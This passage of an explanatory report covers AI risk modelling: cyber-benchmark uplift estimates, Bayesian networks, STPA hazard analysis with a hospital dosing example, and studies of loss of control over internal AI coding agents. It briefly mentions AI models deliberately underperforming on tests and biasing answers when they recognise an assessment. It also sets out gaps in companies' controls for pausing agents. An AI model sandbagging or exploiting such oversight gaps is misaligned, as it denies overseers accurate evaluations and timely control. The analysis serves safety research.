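The key risk indicators were two benchmarks, chosen from about two dozen. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team took on each puzzle measures its difficulty. BountyBench tests whether an AI system can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team estimated the damage at two levels of capability. The first was the best performance known in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was saturation, which means that an AI model can reliably solve all the tasks.

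In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher again at saturation. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The team also calculated how much each of the four quantities contributed to the change. Because the quantities are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the total increased. In the invented hospital example, the higher success rate accounts for 47% of the rise and the higher damage for 11%. The largest contributor varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per group.

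In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated damage fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The team also found a statistical cause, which was that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline for the number of groups runs from 50 to 300 with a most likely value of 100, the mean is 125. If the estimate with AI runs from 80 to 120 with the same most likely value, the mean is 100. This drop of a fifth doesn't reflect any judgement that fewer groups will attack. If the estimates for the number of attempts and the damage also fall by a fifth, the total falls by almost half.

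The largest increase at October 2025 levels was in the invoice scenario, where the attacker mainly has to deceive people by email. Neither benchmark tests deception, which the team lists as a limitation. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the language model's general assessment of how good AI is at writing such emails. That assessment may well be right, but the benchmark scores provide little support for it.

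### How far the estimators agreed

Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. The model's estimates of the probability of completing a step were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and sums of money were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

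The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities with no upper limit. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

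Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. But if the human experts are closer to the truth, and the language model made the same kind of error in the other eight scenarios, some comparisons will also be wrong, because the results would understate how much of the increase comes from more attacks and larger losses and overstate how much comes from a higher success rate.

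The estimates are also dated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55% by October 2025. Models have since become much better at cyber tasks, so the saturated setting is probably the better guide for 2026 models, at least on Cybench. A benchmark on which every model gets full marks cannot measure further progress, and Murray and colleagues' own criteria exclude saturated benchmarks. To keep such a risk model current, analysts have to find harder tasks and ask the experts again. This weakens one of the main arguments for benchmarks, that they stay useful for longer than a study of a single model.

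### Costs and bands instead of exact probabilities

Other analysts have estimated different quantities. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, estimated how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much less those steps require with AI. Righetti (2025) worked from hypothetical test results, estimating, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a dangerous virus.

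Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands of likelihood instead of precise probabilities. Their formula for a harmful scenario is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The assessor places the result in a wide probability band and combines it with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels. If the three factors are 50%, 10% and 2%, their product is 1 in 1,000, which the assessor might report as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100". Using a band avoids claiming precision that nobody has, but even a wide band can miss the true figure. If the true value of each factor could be as little as a third of the estimate or as much as three times it (with the first factor capped at 100%), the true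 probability could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 56.

The design's main strength is its method for finding hazards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the things it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system performs well and if it performs badly. The method therefore covers both a model that can help an attacker and one that misreads a dose, while the nine cyber scenarios cover only deliberate misuse. Murray and colleagues find the approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios.

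### A network for setting thresholds

Earlier in 2026, Jackson, Raman and other colleagues had proposed a design for a narrower purpose in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. It would estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit at which a developer or regulator should act, for example by pausing a release or ordering an audit. The design uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of input values. In the hospital example, arrows would run from "wrong entry in the dose database" to both "pharmacist misses the dose" and "nurse misses the dose", so the network would include this common-cause failure.

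Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but theirs mostly follows the steps of one attack. The threshold design gives less detail about the attack and more about its surroundings, including safeguards and the defenders' strength. The analyst enters new evidence, such as a test result or an incident, and recalculates the other probabilities.

The tables grow quickly as inputs are added. A variable with three yes-or-no inputs needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which would have to come from experts. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, because the calculation has to start from variables that do not depend on the others. But attacks and defences do form a loop, because firms improve their defences when more attacks succeed, and later attacks then succeed less often. An analyst can get round this by giving each month its own set of variables,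 so that January's attacks affect February's defences, but this adds many more probabilities to estimate. The nine cyber scenarios avoid the loop by leaving out the defenders' response.

### What the modellers have not settled

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of its open problems is how to model quantities that rise and fall together. A risk model with $n$ quantities has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might be correlated, or 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. Most current models treat the quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

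Ignoring a correlation between two quantities can bias a risk estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks two outcomes are equally likely. Either 100 groups attack once each with a 10% success rate, or AI makes the attack so much easier that 300 groups try it with a 30% success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 10 and 90, or 50. An analyst who multiplies the average number of groups by the average success rate gets 200 × 20% = 40. Murray and colleagues say that their method leaves out this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Adding every such link would require dozens more estimates, and the uncertainty in those could outweigh the benefit.

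An error shared across the inputs would distort the estimates more. If evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms on tests, its benchmark scores will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included this possibility, the probability assigned to it would matter more than any other input.

Another problem is checking the results. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make mistakes visible. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and crime statistics show no change, something is wrong with the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI saturates BountyBench. Even that would be difficult to confirm, because AI models and crime trends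 are changing at the same time. There are no statistics for catastrophes that have never happened. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead, such as by comparing its estimate for one step with the result of a randomised uplift study. They also suggested varying each input to see how much the answer changes, which shows where an error would matter but doesn't detect errors.

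Using language models as experts makes the estimates even harder to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator is then the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Agreement with human experts is less reassuring when the experts disagree with each other, and in earlier tests the language model's estimates matched those of only one of two human groups.

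Risk models also have no agreed structure. Analysts can choose among fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other forms, and two teams that model the same scenario differently may produce results that are hard to compare. The workshop's participants mostly accepted this. They expected the field to need several models, and thought agreement on which safeguard helps most might matter more than agreement on the damage in dollars.

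That would be enough for choosing between safeguards, but a threshold requires an absolute number. Participants suggested that many current totals are in effect lower bounds, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios. A total below the limit would therefore not show that the AI system is safe. A total above it would be a reason to act, but only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios are not themselves too high. They could be, given a tenfold gap between two sets of estimators.

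## How loss-based hazard analysis works and the case for it

Loss-based hazard analysis works back from unacceptable losses to their causes, and analysts turn each finding into a design requirement. STPA, the most widely used method of this kind, is based on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that new technology had changed how accidents happen, so engineers needed explanations that go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational causes.

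### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson set out her theory, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in full in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). It replaces an older model in which an accident is a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit a worker. Engineers can prevent the injury by breaking the chain at any link, such as by thickening the wall or putting a barrier around the tank. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson accepts that such models explain the failure of physical devices in fairly simple systems, but she finds them less useful for software, human decisions and organisational culture.

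In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning it comes from the way the parts of a system interact. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a country's airspace. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft would arrive at Chicago at five in the afternoon, and they could collide even if every one worked perfectly. Air traffic controllers prevent this by enforcing a constraint, the minimum distance between aircraft. On Leveson's theory, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces such constraints. Engineers can enforce them with a mechanical interlock or a backup part, and managers and governments can do so with procedures, regulation or insurance.

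STAMP also covers the accidents that the older models explain, because a broken part is one way control can become inadequate. *STPA Primer*, a tutorial on the method, calls these component failure accidents. It contrasts them with component interaction accidents, which design flaws can cause even when no part has failed.

The basic unit of the theory is a control loop, in which a controller (a person, program or organisation) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's picture of the process is called its process model. A program's process model is a set of stored values, and a person's is what they believe about the process. The controller's decision rules, or control algorithm, determine which command to send based on that model. If the model is wrong, a controller can follow good rules and still give a dangerous command.

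### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in December 1999, probably because its software treated a false signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown. Leveson and Thomas attribute the loss to software requirements that left this signal out. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, the requirements included an instruction to ignore such events but did not describe them. In both accounts, the project's engineers knew about the false signal, but the programmers did not get that knowledge in a form they could use.

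Leveson and Thomas suggest that the omission may have seemed harmless because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. But its programmers started it early to spread the load on the processor, so it picked up the false signal. When it began to act on the sensor data, it shut off the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) diagrams the accident as a control loop. Vibration of the legs produced false feedback, which led the computer's process model to represent the spacecraft as being on the ground. The computer then commanded the thrusters to shut down while the craft was still in the air, and they did. A second computer running the same software would not have helped, because it would have given the same command.

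The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause from tests and could not rule out every alternative. The tests showed that the flaw existed and could have destroyed the craft. A STAMP analysis would also cover the people who controlled the project. An outside panel estimated that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

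People's process models can go wrong in the same way. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the ground. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, were designed to stay off in flight, so they did not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

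### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA has four steps, and in the first the analyst lists losses, hazards and constraints. The hospital's main loss is the death or injury of a patient. Two hazards could lead to it:

- **H1:** A patient is receiving a drug at a dose above the safe maximum for that patient.
- **H2:** A patient is going without a drug they urgently need.

Without H2, the hospital could satisfy the analysis by giving nobody any drugs.

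The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, so H1 becomes "patients must not receive a dose above their safe maximum". Another constraint requires staff to detect any overdose that does occur in time to treat it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming solutions at this stage, because "install an alarm" could stop designers from thinking of something better. They also recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe". "The patient receives an unsafe dose", for example, doesn't specify what makes a dose unsafe.

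### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, with commands running down the diagram and feedback running up. For each command, the analyst works out what information the controller needs to issue it safely and where that information comes from. A table can show the main contents of the hospital's diagram.

| Controller | Command | What a safe decision depends on | Feedback available |
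|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Draft an order | The doctor's intention and the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs | The doctor's note and the patient's record at the time of drafting |
| Pharmacist | Approve the draft or return it | Whether the dose suits the patient now | A screen with the draft and the values the model used |
| Nurse | Give the medicine or withhold it | Whether patient, medicine and order match, and whether the dose is plausible | Wristband, label and table of maximum doses |

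Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. The pharmacist's row contains one because the decision depends on the patient's current condition, but the screen shows the values from the time of the draft.

The diagram shows which commands a controller can send, but the recipient might not obey them. A nurse, for example, can refuse to give a medicine, and sometimes should. Because the diagram shows functions, it can include both a manager setting priorities and a computer opening a valve.

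### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types to consider. For the pharmacist's approval, the analyst might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist does not approve a correct draft for a patient who urgently needs the drug. | H2 |
| Given | The pharmacist approves a draft with a dose above the safe maximum for the patient's current weight. | H1 |
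| Too early, too late or out of order | The pharmacist approves a draft before the lab reports a kidney test that affects the dose. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Approval of a daily dose stays in force after the patient's kidneys begin to fail. | H1 |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the hospital's software treats "approve" and "cancel" as separate commands, the same problem appears as a "cancel" command that comes too late.

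The context has to describe the actual conditions. "The pharmacist approves the draft while wrongly believing that the patient weighs 30 kg" would be a mistake, because it includes one cause and could hide others. The analyst also assumes the worst case, in which existing safeguards fail. The nurse's check reduced the number of harmful orders in the event tree, but in STPA an unsafe approval stays in the table even if the nurse might catch the error.

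The analyst can then reverse each entry to get a constraint on one controller. The second row becomes "the pharmacist must not approve a dose above the safe maximum for the patient's current weight". The pharmacist may still have no way to meet this constraint.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why an unsafe control action might happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. The process model may be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misreads it. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's reported wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, and the automatic brake controller may then treat the moving aircraft as stationary.

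The analyst also looks for ways a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, a pharmacist might reduce a dose while an infusion pump on the ward keeps running at the old rate.

Leveson and Thomas warn against simply listing causes such as "sensor failure" or "delay". A scenario has to connect them into an explanation, because some accidents happen only when several causes combine.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a child a drug at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and anything above 6 mg per kilogram is dangerous. The child's record gives a weight of 30 kg, which was a parent's estimate, so the model drafts an order for 150 mg. A nurse then weighs the child and enters the true weight, 20 kg. When the pharmacist opens the draft later, it still shows 30 kg. The pharmacist confirms that 150 mg is correct for that weight and approves the order. On the ward, the wristband and label match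 the order, and 150 mg is below the maximum in the nurses' table, which lists one figure for each drug regardless of the patient's weight. The child therefore receives 7.5 mg per kilogram, which is above the dangerous level.

The model calculated the right dose for the weight in the record, the pharmacist followed the procedure, and the record system stored the new weight correctly. The approval is still the second unsafe control action in the table. It happened because the pharmacist's process model was out of date, since the hospital had no way to pass a new weight on to an existing draft.

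### From a scenario to a requirement

Telling pharmacists to be more careful would achieve little here, since the screen gives them no sign that the weight has changed. The analyst could instead write this requirement for the ordering software:

> If any entry in the patient's record that was used to draft an order changes before a nurse gives the medicine, the software must block the order until a pharmacist reviews it against the current record.

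The requirement applies until the nurse gives the medicine because a weight can also change after the pharmacist has approved the order. It covers "any entry" because a changed drug list or kidney result can cause the same problem. Testers can check it by changing the weight in a dummy record after the model has drafted an order and seeing whether the software still accepts the pharmacist's old approval.

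A new safeguard can create new hazards, so the analyst has to apply the method again. Patients' weights vary slightly from day to day. If every 100-gram change blocks an order, urgent medicines will be late (H2), and pharmacists may start clearing the blocks without reading them. The hospital might therefore ignore changes that alter the dose by less than 5% and let a doctor override the block in an emergency.

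Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem with TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its advice could distract pilots during take-off or landing, so the designers let them switch the advice off. Pilots might then leave it off at other times, so airlines had to control that danger with procedures and training.

### Why Leveson leaves out likelihood

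An analyst who had thought of the late weight change could add it to an event tree and estimate its probability. Leveson's objections concern whether that estimate would be meaningful and how people would use it.

Her first objection is that software does not fail at random. Leveson and Thomas cite an example requirement from an aviation guideline, that an aircraft lose all wheel braking on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. They think this may have been reasonable when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can ensure it for brakes that depend on software. How often the hospital's weight error occurs depends on circumstances, as with the errors from faint photocopies, and a new routine for weighing patients could change it overnight.

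New systems also have no history, and records of older systems are of little use if the new one differs significantly from them. Designers make many important decisions before a detailed design exists. Citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Leveson and Thomas add that people are very bad at judging the likelihood of unusual events. They also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A defender of probabilities could use the same case, because the manufacturer's claim was definite enough for two malfunctions to cast serious doubt on it.

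Leveson's most practical objection is that a low probability estimate can lead people to stop looking for causes. In the 1970s, engineers at a chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert and put its chance of contributing to an accident at zero. Its composition and the way it was made changed over the years. The catalyst was involved in two explosions at the company's plants, but the designers of a new plant still left it out of their risk assessment, and that plant also had a serious accident. Leveson and Thomas say they have often seen project teams dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even though there was a reasonable explanation of how they could occur.

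The catalyst case is weaker evidence against probabilities than it seems. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, so a careful analyst would not have assigned zero, and would have revised any other low figure after the first explosion. But Leveson also claims that organisations tend to record a low number and stop thinking about it. Better mathematics does not fix that. Her remedy is to write down the assumptions behind a design and check them during operation, which an organisation can do whether or not it uses probabilities. Leveson and Thomas concede that it may not be politically possible to stop people from using low likelihoods to dismiss hazards.

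They also argue that a probability doesn't help a designer decide what to build. If an assessor had told the hospital that weight errors would harm one child in ten years, the programmers would still not have known how to prevent them, whereas the loss scenario led directly to a requirement. Probabilistic assessments can also lead to design changes, as the vent at the Tooele incinerator shows, but there the scenario was useful regardless of its probability.

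### Objections and replies

The analysis still depends on judgement, even without numbers. One analyst might notice that the pharmacist's screen shows an old copy of the weight, while another might draw "patient data" as a single arrow and miss the problem. Leveson and Thomas try to limit such differences by having analysts write each unsafe control action in a fixed form that names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. They also argue that many mistakes in the diagram matter little, because an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still find the same problem in the fourth step, when looking for missing feedback.

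The fourth step leaves the most room for judgement. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because new analysts can get stuck there. Thomas (2024) cautions in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. A fixed form helps a reviewer see that an entry has no context, but someone still needs to know relevant facts about the setting, such as that hospitals reweigh children.

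Analysts also cannot prove that they have found everything. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is plausible because a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, the problem must lie in the command itself, its timing or its duration. But this does not show that analysts have found every context or cause within each type. For example, Leveson and Thomas's list of reasons why an aircraft's brakes might not register a landing ends with "etc." Thomas presents his formal approach as a way to review scenarios for gaps, which is a more modest aim than proof.

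Kaplan and Garrick would put the missing scenarios in a row called "other" and estimate how often they occur. Leveson and Thomas instead recommend monitoring the assumptions on which the analysis depends. For example, the designers of TCAS assumed that traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would not exceed that over the next 20 years, so someone has to check whether traffic has exceeded that level. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, several assumptions about who was in control had already stopped being true. Two air traffic controllers should have been on duty, but for some time only one had been working at night. The designers had also assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted the controller, but one of the airlines had not done so for a long time. Checking either assumption could have given a warning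 before the accident. Monitoring assumptions doesn't measure how much the analysts have missed, and it can't catch an assumption that nobody wrote down.

STPA also doesn't rank its findings by risk. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can trace every finding to a loss and rank the findings by how much the stakeholders care about that loss. This helps distinguish a leaked record from a death, but all four findings in the hospital's table lead to the death or injury of a patient. If the hospital can afford to fix only one, it needs another basis for choosing. It could consider the cost of each fix, or bring likelihood back in with a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood with severity.

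The amount of work is a related problem. If the hospital's system has ten commands, and the analyst finds three dangerous contexts for each command under each of the four types, there will be 120 unsafe control actions. Five causes for each would make 600 scenarios, and the analyst isn't allowed to drop any for being unlikely. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram, in which a whole flight crew, for example, is one controller, and adding detail only where needed. They also recommend starting early, citing a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage, after which changes become expensive.

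STPA's developers claim that, in many comparisons, it found everything that older methods found and more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at their own workshops, so the claim carries less weight than independent experiments would.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from everyday work instead of a list of losses. His central idea is that people constantly adjust their work to the time, equipment and information they have. These adjustments are usually why work goes well, but several ordinary ones can combine to cause an accident.

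The analyst describes each activity, or function, by six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, the time available, and what controls it. The analyst then looks at how each function normally varies and how that variation affects the others. In the hospital, a doctor may write up all the notes at the end of a round, so the model's drafts reach the pharmacist in a batch. Another ward may be using the scales that morning, so the nurse weighs the child late. The pharmacist may work through the batch quickly to get the medicines out on time. Each of these variations is normal, but together they make the pharmacist more likely to approve a draft before the child's new weight is in the record.

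An STPA analyst would probably concentrate on the missing link between the record and the draft, while a FRAM analyst might ask why the weight arrives so late and suggest weighing children before the doctor's round. The hospital could do both. But a FRAM analyst needs to know how people really work, usually from interviews or observation, and nobody works with the model until the hospital introduces it. An STPA analyst can start from a proposed design, while it is still easy to change.

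## Loss-based analyses of AI systems

Engineers have mostly used STPA on systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where everyone agrees that a crash or a release of radioactivity is a loss. People agree less about what an AI system must not do, and training can give a model behaviour that its developers never specified. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines whether STPA still works under these conditions by applying it to three machine-learning systems. The paper presents a guideline based on the results, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

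### Three machine-learning systems

| System | Who makes the final decision | What the analysts drew on | Losses they listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical model in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature babies | A clinician | A meeting with the development team and a published paper | Death or injury, time, the physician's reputation, patients' privacy |
| Software in Canada that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient | The software | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Death or injury, quality of life, efficiency, money |
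| Text-to-image models that artists use to sketch scenes for videos | The artist | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |

Rismani did the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the results. Leveson and Thomas already let stakeholders count anything they value as a loss, so the wider range of losses did not require a new method, and PHASE mainly adds prompts for finding these losses. The analyst considers death, injury and damage, then poor performance and its effects on money or reputation, and then harms such as injustice or lost privacy. For these last harms, PHASE recommends using regulations, published lists of harms and the views of the people affected.

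Rismani and colleagues made a bigger change to how they drew the system's boundaries. Developers can choose a model's data and settings, but those the team spoke to said they had little insight into what the model then learns. The team therefore drew boundaries around work that people can control, such as collecting data, building the model and using it, which gave three control diagrams for each case. Dividing a system into stages could lead analysts to study its parts one at a time, which STPA was meant to prevent. The team replies that an analyst can follow a problem from one diagram to the next because the stages share commands and feedback, but the analyst can do this only if the diagrams show those connections.

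One hazard in the sepsis case is that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby. The model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a misdiagnosis, for example if the clinician doesn't understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test. An analyst tracing the causes of the hazard might find them in the training data, the model, the clinician's understanding, or several of these.

Other findings concerned how companies organise their work. Teams that build models often use data that someone else collected earlier, and have no way to report problems back. In the text-to-image case, an analyst responsible for ethics sent requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passed them to the data scientists. The analyst got no feedback on whether the data met them. Rismani and colleagues suggest requiring someone to approve the data's quality.

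The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge might enter incorrect information because the program returns a score without indicating that the information was poor. The hospital's pharmacist has the same problem with a screen that doesn't show that a weight has changed. But the COMPAS example also lists "the judge misuses the system" as a hazard, without specifying what counts as misuse.

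### Software that changes roles

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's third step, identifying unsafe control actions, needed hardly any modification. Drawing the control diagram was harder, because an AI system can advise in one setting and control in another. The sepsis alarm normally informs clinicians, but if a hospital requires its physicians to follow the alarm, the same software in effect controls them.

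This could happen in the invented hospital without anyone deciding it. If managers told pharmacists to approve every draft unless they could document an error within a minute, the diagram would still show a pharmacist who can return a draft, but in most cases the model's draft would determine the dose. An analyst working only from job descriptions would miss this.

PHASE also asks analysts to look for losses that arise when a model's abilities change. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model, pharmacists who have learned where the old one went wrong may look for errors in the wrong places. The team says that traditional STPA, used on systems with fixed capabilities, does not typically consider such changes. This overstates the novelty, because the chemical company's catalyst also changed over the years while its engineers relied on an old judgement. But AI suppliers change their products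 much more often, so it is useful to ask analysts about these changes specifically.

The team tried an early version of PHASE with students in a graduate course and revised it after their feedback. The trial helped make the guideline clearer but did not measure whether people who use it find more hazards. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

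### Ethical losses

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) moved further from physical safety by applying STPA to ethical principles. For transparency, they listed eight losses, such as the loss of records about training data and of the ability to explain a decision to users. They linked the losses to eleven hazards and renamed unsafe control actions "unethical AI actions".

One such action is giving a wrong explanation. This might happen because the developers chose an unsuitable method or unsuitable data for generating explanations. Zhou and Chen derive several requirements from this, including that the system must show users how faithful each explanation is. An explanation is faithful if the factors it cites are the ones that produced the output.

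Zhou and Chen illustrate their platform with software that shortlists job applicants. The supplier answers questions about its product, ethics specialists accept the answers or send them back, and a regulator checks the result. They report no participants and no measurements of whether applicants were treated more fairly.

The example shows that analysts can apply STPA's steps to losses that injure nobody, but the steps add less here than they did for the hospital. One loss is the loss of records about how the developers trained the model, the matching hazard is that nobody obtained those records, and the matching constraint is that someone should write them, so all three restate one checklist item. The analysis also considers only whether someone provides an action, not its timing or duration.

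An analyst could start instead from what an applicant could lose, such as a job they were qualified for. The hazard might be that the software ranks applicants partly on gaps in employment, which penalises people who took time off to raise children. The unsafe control action would be a recruiter rejecting everyone below a cut-off before anyone has checked what the ranking depends on. The analyst would list missing records as one reason nobody noticed the problem.

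### The published rules of a generic AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues studied AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. Such agents can alter the company's software and infrastructure. The team defines loss of control in this setting as people losing the ability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

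The team combined public documents into a description of a generic company instead of examining a real one from the inside. The documents were the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their reports on particular models, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The team then applied System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 thesis at MIT. STECA is for systems that exist only as a written concept. For each control action in the document, the analyst asks which controller takes it, what it acts on and what feedback the controller gets. The analyst also checks whether someone is responsible for each part of safety and whether the controllers coordinate, and records anything the document leaves out as a finding. For example,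 if the hospital's plan included the sentence "the model will be suspended if errors increase", the analyst would record that the plan doesn't name anyone to suspend the model or count the errors.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points on which the published rules were incomplete or needed checking for consistency. The documents were fairly detailed about technical controls and much less so about who governs them. Four control actions had no named executor:

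- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so outsiders might expect to find out who is responsible for them. The documents also describe software that enforces access rules, but don't identify who writes those rules. They name nobody responsible for noticing how far the rules have loosened overall if staff grant many small exceptions, each reasonable by itself.

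The team also found that a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that the documents name nobody with the matching power to narrow that use. This gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the team's own table of controls gives the same officer general authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents still don't make clear who can pause or cut back a model that staff are already using, which is the decision that matters most in an emergency.

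Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned all these roles without saying so publicly. The findings therefore show what an outsider cannot verify, and a company could answer them by naming the people responsible. Combining several companies' documents could also hide problems, because a control that one company describes can fill a gap in another's rules. A real company might have more gaps than the generic one.

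### Late commands and gradual drift

For the STPA part of the study, the team drew a simple diagram with three controllers: the safety staff, a software engineer and the agent. The team derived 22 unsafe actions from seven control actions. In one, the safety staff stop an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen even if they recognise the danger immediately, because the company's procedure for approving the decision takes too long. Stopping an agent that is working normally also counts as unsafe, much as withholding an urgent drug is a hazard in the hospital.

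The team began with six losses: intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over the company's infrastructure or code. The list does not include the death or injury of people outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, but argue that including society's losses would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. That is a sensible way to limit the work, but the analysis depends heavily on who draws up the list. A regulator would probably start with harm to the public, and might then reach different conclusions about which delays a company can accept.

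The study also supports the complaint that STPA creates a lot of work. Even this simple diagram led to about 250 loss scenarios, or roughly 11 for each unsafe control action. A language model generated the scenarios and the team verified them, but they were too detailed to be useful, so a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general patterns. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model in this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider. Jackson and colleagues raised a similar concern about using language models to estimate probabilities.

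The team used FRAM to ask how safeguards could weaken while everyone does their job normally. It modelled six activities, including writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and found four patterns:

- **Safeguards loosen together.** One set of policies governs every activity, and pressure to work faster leads staff to relax several controls at once.
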